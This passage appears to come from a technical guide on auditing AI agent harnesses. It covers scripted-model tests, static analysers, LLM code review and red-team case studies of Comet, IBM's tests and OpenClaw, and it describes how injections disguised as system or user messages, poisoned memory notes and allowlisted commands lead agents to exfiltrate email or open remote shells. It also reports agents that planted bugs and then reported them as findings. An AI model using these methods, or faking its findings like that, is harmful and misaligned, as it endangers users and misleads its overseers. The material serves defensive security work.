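Automated reviews can make the same mistake. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet security company Cloudflare uses language models to search its own code for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare divides each repository into cells by area and class of attack, and creates new tasks for cells that have had little review. It found that an error from the model provider sometimes arrives as ordinary text in a successful response, so a run that never examined the code looks like one that examined it and found no vulnerabilities.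 Its system now requeues any search that ends with no findings.

### Testing with a scripted model

Some behaviour can be hard to see in the source, such as a library resending requests on its own, so auditors also run the harness. They replace the real model with a scripted model, a small program that returns text chosen by the tester. This lets the tester directly set m, the sequence of model outputs in I1.

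To demonstrate the double refund, the tester runs the shop's real harness with a test database and a fake payment service. The script emits one tool call, for the £39 refund that Ben approved. The fake service records the refund, then drops the connection without responding. After the retry worker has run, the service's records show two refunds of £39. The tester did not have to manipulate a model to show the violation, and in this case the tool call was correct.

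Testing for the leaked name takes two runs. In Ana's session, the script asks for a refund on Carol's order and then copies its entire next input into its reply to Ana. The tester changes the name in Carol's record, runs the script again and compares the replies. Because the script copies its whole input, identical replies mean that the inputs were also identical, so no model could distinguish the two runs at that point. Testing for a leak that appears only after another tool call requires a script that makes that call first.

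Developers of agent systems already use such stand-ins, but mostly on the easier parts of the code. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the existing tests of ten widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, concentrating on the code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in that code. When the researchers planted small faults in it, about a third of the faults made at least one test fail.

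They then sampled 700 branching conditions from that code and checked whether the tests tried every outcome. The tests did so for 15 of the 30 policy guards, a higher share than for any other kind of condition. They did so for only 14 of the 98 conditions that control the agent's workflow and 9 of the 51 that handle error recovery. The guards are a small part of the sample, but the pattern fits the invented shop, where the approval check works and the retry worker doesn't.

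In a security test, the safest place to insert fake model output is as raw text, before the harness parses it. The model could output any text, including malformed calls and negative amounts, and the later code then receives only what the real parser produces. A tester who inserts the fake output deeper in the code has to show that some model output could lead to that input. Impossible inputs caused some of the false alarms from HarnessTester, a tool built by Xiong and colleagues in which a language model writes tests for agent harnesses. One test passed an internet address in brackets to a function whose caller always removes the brackets first.

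HarnessTester's results are good evidence that such tests find real flaws. It found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper was released. In Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, one test put a made-up password inside a nested list in a tool call. The harness was supposed to mask passwords in its saved history, but its masking function skipped nested lists. Most of the 122 bugs were probably not security flaws, since the tool looks for incorrect behaviour in general and only one bug received a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. HarnessTester also found only 43 of 250 old bugs, even though the researchers specified which functions or classes the developers had later repaired.

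A failed test with a scripted model proves that the harness permits the violation. The invariant covers every possible model output, so the finding is valid even when owners object that their model would never make the scripted call. Tests with real models and hostile content can measure how often a real model makes the call and how easily an attacker can cause it.

A passed test proves much less, because it covers one script, one timing and one set of fake services. It also can't show whether a safeguard is useful. The harness for small open models described in *Mingbird* (2026) has 628 tests, all of which run without a live model. One runs the guards against a scripted loop. The paper states that such tests cannot distinguish a guard that never acts in real use from one that helps.

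### Static analysis

Static analysers search code for flaws without running it. Many use taint analysis, which marks values an attacker may influence and follows them through the program to see whether they reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs shell commands.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source analyser for agent applications written mainly in Python. It sends each file to one of four scanners. The first applies taint analysis to Python code, treating tool parameters and model responses as untrusted. The second looks for passwords and keys. The third reads configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and flags settings such as access to the whole filesystem. The fourth looks for excessive privileges, such as administrator rights without a password. A rule engine merges the results under 57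 rules and gives each result a confidence score. Developers can choose to block a release when a result scores 0.92 or more, and the tool hides results below 0.30.

The Agent Audit paper reports a test of the tool on 22 code samples in which experts had marked 42 flaws. Agent Audit found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real flaws it found, was 95% (40/42), and its precision, the share of its reports that were real, was 87% (40/46). Semgrep, a widely used general analyser, found 10 of the 42 with no false alarms. The paper gives Bandit, another general tool, 11 hits and 26 misses. These add up to 37 flaws instead of 42, so Bandit's stated recall of 29.7% isn't comparable with the others.

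The 42 flaws aren't a random sample. The same people built the tool and the benchmark, and 22 of the flaws are exposed credentials or faulty MCP settings, which have recognisable formats and which general tools barely check for. Even with a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide, from about 84% to 99% for recall and from 74% to 94% for precision. The result shows that a scanner made for agents finds flaws that a general one misses, but it is weak evidence of how many Agent Audit would find in a system its developers had never seen.

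The analyser gives a flaw inside a tool function a starting confidence of 0.90 and multiplies this by 0.20 if it detects a cleaning step. It counts Python's `isinstance()` as a cleaning step, although checking that a value is text doesn't make the text safe. On those numbers alone, such a check would lower the score to 0.18 and hide a real command injection.

Zhang, Li and colleagues put ClawAudit, their analyser for OpenClaw, through a harder test. They wrote its rules from 229 advisories published before April 2026, then ran them once on 217 later ones. The rules detected 67% of the later advisories with Semgrep as the search engine and 75% with CodeQL. The engines' standard rules detected 22% and 14%, respectively. The measure is generous because it counts any alarm in a file that the developers later repaired as a detection, even if the alarm was about a different problem.

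The researchers then scanned the whole of OpenClaw as it stood in June 2026. The Semgrep version raised 3,473 alarms. In a sample of 25, three matched the pattern the rule was meant to find. The CodeQL version also got three out of 25, so both had a precision of 12%. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than 14 working weeks to read all 3,473. The two tools are different, but the gap between 12% and Agent Audit's 87% is a reason to be cautious about precision figures from small samples of code selected for their flaws, because a real repository contains mostly harmless code, which gives a tool many more chances to raise false alarms.

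ClawAudit did best on flaws that follow a recognisable code pattern. It found 13 of 15 cases in which a program follows a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) out of its permitted folder, while Semgrep's standard rules found none. It did poorly on incomplete lists of forbidden items, because a list that lacks an entry looks like a complete one. OpenClaw's configuration guard had this flaw. An auditor needs a written invariant to detect it.

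A standard rule would probably find none of the violations in the invented shop's table. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it cannot connect the refund that one function queues with the payment that another sends. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) addresses the wider problem by adding information about what an operation depends on and the security context it runs in, and it collects 67 real agent repositories for studying this. Even then, someone has to give the analyser the rule that a refund may happen only once.

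### Review with language models

Language models can check code against a written invariant, which pattern rules cannot do. The largest public examples of this kind of review from 2026 come from projects that search for vulnerabilities in general.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme of the same name in which OpenAI supplies models and the security firm Trail of Bits supplies engineers to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The engineers agree on the scope with a project's maintainers, set the objectives and refine the prompts. The models search the code, look for vulnerabilities similar to known ones, write tests from the project's specifications and filter out weak candidate findings. An engineer then reviews every security issue by hand before a maintainer sees it. The engineer reproduces the evidence, compares it with the project's threat model, removes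 duplicates and reassesses the severity.

According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. They opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes), 37 of which maintainers had merged, and filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were already closed with a fix. These counts exclude private reports and include new features and test tooling as well as security fixes. The firm doesn't say how many candidate bugs its engineers rejected, so readers can't calculate the models' precision.

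Trail of Bits attributes the false alarms to models that, without guidance, rated everything as critical. Project documents that defined the threat model and severity criteria helped most, and the firm calls the security documentation of PyCA, a Python cryptography project, "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. A maintainer quoted on the firm's project page says that other AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but almost always wrong about the project's security model. The firm chose the quotation, but it fits the experience of OpenClaw's maintainers with invalid reports. Owners who write down the trust model before the audit will therefore probably save the reviewers a good deal of time.

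Cloudflare relies more heavily on automation. In its pipeline, a group of agents first maps the repository, including its trust boundaries and entry points. Other agents, called hunters, each search for one class of attack and can compile and run code in a sandbox. Before filing a candidate finding, a hunter must state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. This removes reports in which the attacker gains only access they already had, such as the ability to write to the database.

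Ordinary code then checks that the files named in the candidate exist, and a separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, tries to disprove it. Cloudflare had observed earlier, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that a second agent with a different prompt and model removes noise that the first one misses when it reviews its own work. Each confirmed finding also needs a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original code. Cloudflare added this rule because agents sometimes edited the source until their attack worked and then reported the bug they had created. A different model later judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production.

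By June 2026 the hunters had produced 20,799 candidates, and about 12,057 of them (58%) had survived the attempts to disprove them. Cloudflare combined the survivors with findings from another system, for a total of 13,841. It removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 that concerned the wrong repository or carried little risk, and passed the remaining 7,245 to its engineering teams.

These figures show how much filtering the candidates needed, but not how many of the 7,245 are real or how many flaws the pipeline missed. Cloudflare hasn't published how many its engineers confirmed. It gives no recall figure because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code, and it reports that repeated runs keep finding new ones. The share of candidates rejected at validation fell from 40% to 11% over time. Cloudflare credits better information from the mapping stage, though a more lenient validator would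 produce the same drop.

A model that reviews code is also an agent that reads untrusted text, and a comment in a plugin could tell it to report that the plugin is safe. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues say in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that the company's commercial version treats source code as evidence and not as instructions, but no prompt can guarantee that a model will do this. The service also checks each tool call against an access policy before it runs, which limits what a deceived reviewer can do but doesn't make its verdict reliable. A "holds" entry in the coverage table should therefore never be based only on a model's verdict.

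### Coverage and the cost of false alarms

Cloudflare tunes its hunters to over-report because a missed flaw does more harm than a false alarm that another agent can dismiss. That makes sense for a company that can run up to 200 workers at once and has built a system to sort the output. A small shop with one programmer couldn't check that much output and would be likely to miss a real violation far down the list. It would do better with a few narrow rules, such as one that reports any new use of the payment key.

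Repairs also take time. At a later count, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, and 1,376 were still unpatched.

Most evidence on code review by language models comes from ordinary software. Patch the Planet began with projects such as curl, Python and several cryptography libraries, and Cloudflare searched its own network code. Many flaws in such software are memory errors or mistakes in handling malformed data, which a test can often expose by crashing the program. The double refund doesn't crash the program, and it is wrong only because it violates I2. Bug counts from curl are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would review an agent's permissions.

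Some of the working methods probably carry over, because they concern the reviewer more than the software. Cloudflare got better results when it asked a model to look for one class of attack in one function, and stated the trust boundary, than when it asked for vulnerabilities in a whole repository. Each cell in the coverage table is a task of about that size. The invented shop's auditors could ask a model to look for any path by which the courier plugin's replies reach `payments.send` without a fresh permission check, and require a scripted-model test that fails on the unmodified harness. An auditor can confirm such a test in minutes. If the model finds nothing, the cell stays at "not examined" until a person has traced the path.

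## Testing the running agent with hostile content

Auditors next replace the scripted model with the real one and give the agent hostile content, which is text that an outsider could have written to make the agent break an invariant. They do this to learn whether a stranger could cause a violation by sending the shop a ticket, and how often that would work.

These tests also uncover violations in which each step looks harmless on its own. Suppose the invented shop still lets any session write to the agent's memory. Someone at the courier company writes a delivery note that leads the agent to save a reminder to include full customer details whenever it asks about a parcel. The next day Carol asks where her kettle is, and the agent follows the reminder and sends her phone number and order history to the courier. Saving a note, reading a note and asking about a parcel are all ordinary work,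 so a reviewer checking each function separately might approve all three. Together they violate I3, because Carol's record has reached someone who is neither Carol nor authorised staff.

### Designing a test

The auditors start with one invariant, here I3, and a copy of the system that contains invented customers. Fake mail, payment and courier services record everything they receive. Carol's test record contains a phone number that appears nowhere else.

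The auditors then put the hostile text where an outsider could put it. They attach the delivery note to a ticket and submit it through the ordinary form, because pasting the text into the model's input would skip the code that converts attachments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *BrowseSafe++*, a collection of web pages for testing browser agents, that converting a page from one format to another can remove or alter an injection. Outsiders can also write in more places than an owner might expect. For example, Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* points out that an attacker can leave instructions in a comment on someone else's website.

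Before the first attempt, the auditors define success as an effect they can observe, for example that the fake courier service receives Carol's phone number. The model's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded, because it may report a refund that the harness refused, or look normal after the model has leaked a record. Recognising an attack also doesn't reliably stop a model from following it. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on pages containing injections, and separately asked the same models whether those pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack when asked.

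A control run uses the same ticket with a clean delivery note. If the courier receives Carol's number in that run too, the shop has a leak that doesn't depend on an attacker.

The model's output varies from run to run, so the auditors repeat the test many times. They restore the system to the same saved state before each attempt, because a reminder saved in one attempt could otherwise cause the next to succeed. For every attempt, they log the model and harness versions, the settings, the full input, each tool call, the harness's response and the effects.

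For each attempt, the log shows whether the model ignored the hostile text or made the forbidden call and the harness refused it. If the model ignored the text every time, the test never exercised the harness's check, and the auditors would still need a scripted model to test it.

### The Comet audit

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, before its launch. The assistant can read the current page and the browsing history, and operate the browser much as a person would. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the April 2025 audit.

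The engineers began with TRAIL, the firm's threat-modelling method. Trail of Bits (2025) explains that analysts draw a trust boundary wherever a security control limits, or should limit, a connection between components. They group components that share boundaries into trust zones, then consider who might misuse each connection and how. Some of these scenarios become findings after further investigation.

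Comet had two main trust zones. The user's computer held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history moved data between the two. An attacker who controlled a web page might therefore be able to use those tools to take private data from a site where the user was signed in.

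The engineers found that a hostile page could get the assistant to follow its instructions by presenting them as directions for summarising the page, a security check, a message from the system, or a request from the user. They used these four techniques to build five exploits, most of which combined two techniques. In all five, when a user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, the assistant took the user's emails from Gmail and sent them to the attacker's server. Several relied on an address on the attacker's site that redirected the browser to Gmail. The assistant fetched a page, followed a redirect and submitted some text, which are all routine browser actions.

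Trail of Bits describes an exploit that contained three accidental misspellings. When the engineers corrected them, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and did not act on it. A tester who had tried only the correctly spelled version would have recorded a pass. The account includes no attempt counts or success rates, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The firm draws five recommendations from the audit:

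- Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
- Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate trust levels, with different validation rules.
- Build a library of injection techniques and test the system against it regularly.
- Give the agent only the permissions that its core function needs.
- Validate, sanitise and monitor the text that reaches the model, as for any other untrusted input.

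Ordinary code can fully enforce limits on permissions. Keeping trust levels separate is harder, because the model processes a trust label on a web page as just more text.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. But in August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published another injection attack on Comet. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) quotes Brave's explanation that when a user asked for a summary, Comet gave the model part of the page without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. An attacker could again reach the user's emails. Perplexity may well have blocked the exploits it knew about, but the design that made them possible seems to have remained.

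### Two penetration tests of proprietary agents

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents. The team wanted to know whether proprietary products, which have stricter coding standards and formal reviews, had the same weaknesses. Both of the products they tested did.

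One product was an assistant that resolves GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a software project's page. When a developer tags an issue, the assistant looks for the relevant code, suggests a fix and can write it. The testers considered attacks by a contributor, who can only read the code and open issues, and by an owner, who can also change the code. They had the source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a copy of the product in an isolated environment. They say the source code saved time but that a determined attacker could have managed without it.

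The assistant compared each reported error with its own copy of the project, and when the two disagreed, it often trusted the report. A contributor could therefore report an invented error and instruct the assistant to edit its copy of the code to match. That edit then influenced the fix the assistant proposed. The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an injection failed, and attackers could practise on their own projects before targeting a more valuable one.

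The most serious finding concerned the assistant's terminal tool. It accepted only commands on a list and rejected certain options, but some permitted commands have little-known features that run other programs. The testers used an issue to run their own code on the hosting platform and open a remote shell, which let them type further commands. From there they could reach cloud storage containing copies of other projects that used the assistant.

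The other product let customers build chatbots from ready-made tools or their own Python code. Any customer can build a malicious chatbot, so the testers excluded that case and looked for ways to get from a chatbot into the platform itself. They asked the model for code that would open a remote shell. It flagged the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform's debugging page was worse because it let customers run their own code without the model. The container running this code had no limits on outbound connections. It held certificates and internal addresses, and it kept files from earlier sessions that another customer might be able to read.

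Afterwards, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protection they had relied on, and identified three causes:

- User approval. The GitHub assistant's developers said that anyone who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting can hide text from a person reading the page while the assistant still receives it, so people could approve instructions they had never seen.
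- Pattern matching. The terminal tool compared commands with fixed lists, and a match with the permitted list skipped the check against the forbidden one.
- Trust in existing infrastructure. The cloud systems had hosted ordinary applications before, and their monitoring raised no alarm because the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service.

The team recommends sandboxes, access rules that depend on the user and the task, checks on inputs and outputs, and logs of the agent's own steps. These systems did not always keep such logs.

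Two products can't show how common such flaws are in proprietary software. The paper also gives no success rates for its injections. But most of the weaknesses were in the code and the hosting environment, where a more resistant model would have made little difference. Exploiting the debugging page, for example, required no hostile content.

### Finding attack paths with a graph

In both audits, people decided which paths to attack. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that automates much of that choice. AgentLens parses an agent's code and settings into a graph. Each node is a component, such as a tool or a function that calls the model, and an edge shows that one component calls another, passes it data or controls whether it runs.

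AgentLens then labels the nodes with suspected weaknesses and with guardrails, such as permission checks and requests for human approval. It gathers the suspected weaknesses from public vulnerability databases and by scanning the code with Claude Code.

A candidate attack path is a route through the graph from a place where outside content enters to an operation that could do harm. AgentLens discards routes that lie entirely within other routes. Where several have the same start, end and weaknesses, it keeps one. If there isn't time to test every remaining path, the auditor can rank them by a score:

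priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Severity is the sum of the scores of the weaknesses along the path. AgentLens divides severity and length by their largest values among the remaining paths, so the path with the highest severity and half the greatest length scores 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. Longer paths rank lower because more steps have to succeed for the attack to work. The researchers chose the weights by experience and tested every path in their own experiments.

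For each path, a language model writes the hostile content and a conversation of up to five turns that leads the agent through ordinary work to the dangerous operation. The agent runs with its usual guardrails. The researchers defined in advance what would count as a violation for each type of flaw, and security experts reviewed the results.

The researchers tested AgentLens on five open-source coding agents. It marked 535 nodes with suspected weaknesses, derived 70 paths and found 44 validated vulnerabilities, 12 of which have received CVE numbers. The work took about 40 minutes per agent. On Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities. AgentFuzz, which tests agents with single prompts, found three, and the static analyser Agent Audit found none that the researchers could validate.

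Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities those agents contain, so Lv and colleagues also tried AgentLens on an OpenClaw version with 20 known flaws. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. The model behind it, Claude Opus 4.6, might have seen public reports of these flaws during training. But the same model working alone found none in one run and two in each of two others, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the method. In five runs on the coding agent Aider, AgentLens found seven or eight vulnerabilities each time. Those runs all used the same graph, so they don't show how much the results would vary if AgentLens rebuilt it.

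"Validated" has a broad meaning here, because AgentLens can write the user's side of the conversation as well as the hostile content. In one Aider test, a project's README presents an internal network address as a source of documentation, and the simulated user asks Aider to fetch it. Aider asks for confirmation but never checks whether the address is internal, and it sends the request once the user agrees. This matters if an honest user might follow a stranger's README on a company server, but much less if the only person who could cause the request already controls the machine. An auditor with a written trust model would rerun the test using only requests that an honest user would plausibly make. The total of 44 also doesn't show how often each attack works.

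### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the invented shop's auditors try the hostile delivery note 50 times and Carol's number never reaches the courier. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 5.8% for 50 attempts and about 1% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The last column of the table applies the bound to an attacker who then makes 50 attempts.

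| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance over 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Fifty failed attacks are therefore weak evidence of safety. If each attack had a 2% chance of success, the auditors would have a 36% chance of seeing no success in 50 attempts, and an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

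*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much longer run. Its automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but it doesn't strictly apply because the attacker learned from earlier attempts. Reading the filter's code would be a better way to find out what it can miss.

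Success rates also differ between malicious tasks, and an average hides this, so auditors should report a separate rate for each task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a 2024 model on five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25. If attacks had a 57% chance of success on each attempt at every task, practically all would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

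### Attackers who adapt and models that change

Real attackers change their text after each failure. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,024 tasks. They began each task with an injection from their collection, most of which came from real websites. If it failed, language models examined the failure and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model running the agent. With rewriting, the range rose to 30.66% to 95.41%.

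The formula for independent attempts fits these results poorly. For GPT-5.5, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate, the formula predicts success on about 27% of tasks within 64 attempts, but the measured rate was 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the original rate was 2.05%, so the formula predicts 73%, but the measured rate was 31%. Rewriting the injections helps the attacker, but some tasks are not vulnerable to any version, so an estimate from the average rate can be too low or too high.

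The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, rewritten injections succeeded on 41% of tasks where the attacker wanted only to change the agent's answer, but on 8% of those where the goal was to change something in the application, such as a stored file. A combined figure would mislead an auditor who cares about changes such as refunds.

Published defences have often looked strong because their developers tested them on fixed sets of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that researchers also test defences outside the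 model on fixed sets. Those defences may still be better, but results from a fixed set don't show how well they would withstand an attacker who has studied them.

Auditors should let testers read the code, see why each attempt failed and try again. The success rate depends on the testers' skill and time, so the report should state both. The owner learns much more from "No success in 300 attempts by two testers over four days, with access to the source code" than from "300 tests passed".

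Changing the model also makes earlier results out of date. CAISI tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time against it. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the updated model on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

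Old attacks are a useful starting point, especially if they worked against a resistant model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, while attacks that worked on the weaker models transferred less often to the resistant ones. If the invented shop moved to a cheaper model, its auditors could begin with the attacks that had succeeded against the old one. If none had succeeded, they would have to develop new ones, because those 300 failures are not evidence of how the cheaper model would respond.

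## Recurring findings in permissions, identity and approval

Some violations don't depend on which model runs the agent. The model makes a reasonable request, and the harness carries it out with the wrong person's permissions or sends money to the wrong account. When Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026, it found four recurring patterns of this kind. Permissions changed as a request passed from one step to the next, one entity had several internal names, the software checked one thing and acted on another, and running tasks kept access that had been revoked.

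### The audit of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its user's own devices and takes requests through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the project had about 388,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 81,000 forks (copies of the code) by late August 2026.

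A request to OpenClaw passes through several layers of software. An adapter for the messaging app checks the sender against a list and identifies the message's session. The Gateway queues the message, and the agent runtime calls the model. If the model's output includes a command to run on the user's machine, the command goes back through the Gateway to the node host, a process on that machine. The node host compares the command with a list of permitted ones, looks for an approval, and then runs the command. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* describes authentication and trust decisions scattered across these layers. Each layer therefore depends on the others for information about who sent the request and what that person may do.

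Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for securing open-source projects. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, says that the firm combined research assisted by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with review by its human experts. The audit led to 27 private advisories, which are vulnerability reports that maintainers can discuss and fix before publishing them. These covered 24 confirmed vulnerabilities: two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. The summary doesn't explain why there were more advisories than vulnerabilities, though duplicates would account for the difference.

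According to ClawBeat, OpenClaw shipped fixes for "all actionable issues" in releases 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS (long-term support). The maintainers may have judged some confirmed vulnerabilities not to be actionable, as that wording does not rule it out. The LTS release is useful for cautious operators because the notes for 2026.8.1 cover 17,675 pull requests and commits, so installing that version for its security fixes also brings in many unrelated changes.

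OpenAI is linked to both the audit programme and the audited project. It runs Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, and it makes Codex. In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and SecurityWeek reported that the company was providing financial and technical support to the new OpenClaw Foundation. These links give little reason to doubt the 24 vulnerabilities, since neither OpenAI nor OpenClaw gains much by inventing them. They give more reason to seek outside confirmation of the claims that nothing was critical and that the repairs work. The absence of critical findings isn't suspicious in itself, since OpenClaw had said in an earlier post that its maintainers closed as invalid 95 of the 109 GitHub reports rated critical. They had published the other 14, however, so the project has had critical flaws.

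ClawBeat's summary does not list any invariants the auditors tested, or give an example or count for any pattern. Readers have to infer from each pattern which invariant the software violated. The engineers probably judged each flaw against OpenClaw's SECURITY.md file, which states whom the software trusts, because Trail of Bits compares findings with a project's threat model as part of the programme. OpenClaw's public advisories contain similar flaws, which may or may not be among the 24.

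### Permissions that change between steps

When one agent hands part of a task to another, the harness has to pass on the identity and permissions of the person who asked. Suppose the invented shop adds a sub-agent that translates tickets written in other languages, and starts it with an existing function:

```python
def start_subagent(task, session=None):
    if session is None:
        session = service_session
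    return run_agent(task, session)
```

A programmer wrote the default for the nightly summary, which runs when no customer is signed in and needs to read every order. The programmer who adds the translator calls `start_subagent(task)` and forgets the second argument, so the default applies and a sub-agent working on Ana's ticket can read every customer's orders. If hostile text in the ticket makes the sub-agent read them, the harness violates I1, because Ana has no permission to read other customers' orders.

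If the function had refused to run without a session, Ana's translation would have failed and somebody would have reported the bug within a day. With the default, the translations work, so nobody complains. Audits turn up excess permissions more often than missing ones, probably because users find the missing ones themselves.

The invariant that this pattern breaks is that no step may have more authority than the step that started it. If P₀ is the set of things that the original person may do, and P₁ to Pₙ are the permissions of the later steps, then:

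P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ

Approvals need separate treatment because they can permit an action that the user may not otherwise take. Ana may not issue refunds, but Ben's approval permits one specific refund on her order. The harness has to add that permission from the approval record, never from model output saying that Ben agreed. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that ordinary code can check, without calling a model, whether a sub-agent's permissions are a subset of those of the agent that started it.

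OpenClaw has had several flaws that gave callers too much authority. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-62195* describes one in the MCP loopback feature that let less trusted callers run tools reserved for the owner. GitLab's advisory database lists another, which involved Apple's iMessage. When the owner had accepted someone for private conversations, OpenClaw treated this as permission to give the agent instructions in group chats too, even though those chats had their own lists of permitted senders.

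A message can also gain authority from how it is labelled in the text the model reads. GitLab lists an OpenClaw flaw in which the harness stored messages from one agent session to another under the role "user", with no record of where they came from. The receiving model could mistake them for instructions from its user. If the receiving session had broader permissions than the sending one, whoever controlled the sender could try to use those permissions.

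Long conversations cause a related problem because many harnesses replace older messages with a summary. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set. An instruction from Carol not to share her phone number with the courier could easily be lost this way. The same paper describes "authority collapse", in which an agent's memory keeps a claim but drops the restrictions that came with its source. For example, "the courier says Carol accepted a replacement" might become "Carol accepted a replacement". Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

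These tests measured what the text contained and what the model did with it. Losing the text causes a violation only when the harness relies on it, for instance when Carol's restriction exists only as a sentence in the conversation and no code checks it.

Auditors should also look for permissions that become too narrow, because programmers tend to work around them. Suppose a harness allowed an action only if everyone whose text is in the model's input had permission to take it. The courier has no permissions in the shop's system, so a single delivery note would stop the agent from doing anything for Ana. If this were left unfixed, the shop would probably end up with a setting that switches the check off. Shah and Kathrotia describe a milder version, in which a summary takes the lowest trust level of any message in it, so one untrusted document makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest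 summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately.

### One entity with several names

The invented shop identifies Ana by a customer number, an email address, a phone number and a display name. The ticket form uses the customer number, the mail function uses the email address, and the courier's plugin uses the phone number. An attacker can exploit any mismatch among these identifiers.

Software makes two basic mistakes about identity. In the first, it treats two names for the same person as two people. For example, if the shop blocks a fraudster's customer number but its email adapter checks only addresses, he can keep writing by email. In the second, one name fits two people, or a person and something else, and the software gives one the other's permissions.

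The invariant has to exclude both. If id(u) is the entity that the name u refers to, s is the state of the system, and a is any action, then:

if id(u) = id(v), then permitted(u, a, s) = permitted(v, a, s)

Every name that a check accepts must also refer to exactly one entity of the right kind, and it must be impossible to make the name refer to a different one. Without the second condition, an attacker could satisfy the formula by taking over the name. In the invented shop, violating this requirement could break I1, I2 or I3, depending on what the name gives access to.

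OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, and each platform's adapter has its own code for checking senders. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* identifies one recurring root cause in the advisories about these adapters: the adapters made security decisions using sender details that can change. If an owner put a username on the list of permitted senders, the adapter would accept messages from whoever held that username at the time, who might later be a stranger.

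NixOS's security tracker describes versions of OpenClaw that accepted a WhatsApp group's ID where the rule required the ID of a sender with elevated rights. A less trusted person could then carry out actions that required stronger authorisation. This mistake is easy to make when software stores both kinds of ID as plain text in one list, because comparing two strings doesn't show whether they identify a person or a group.

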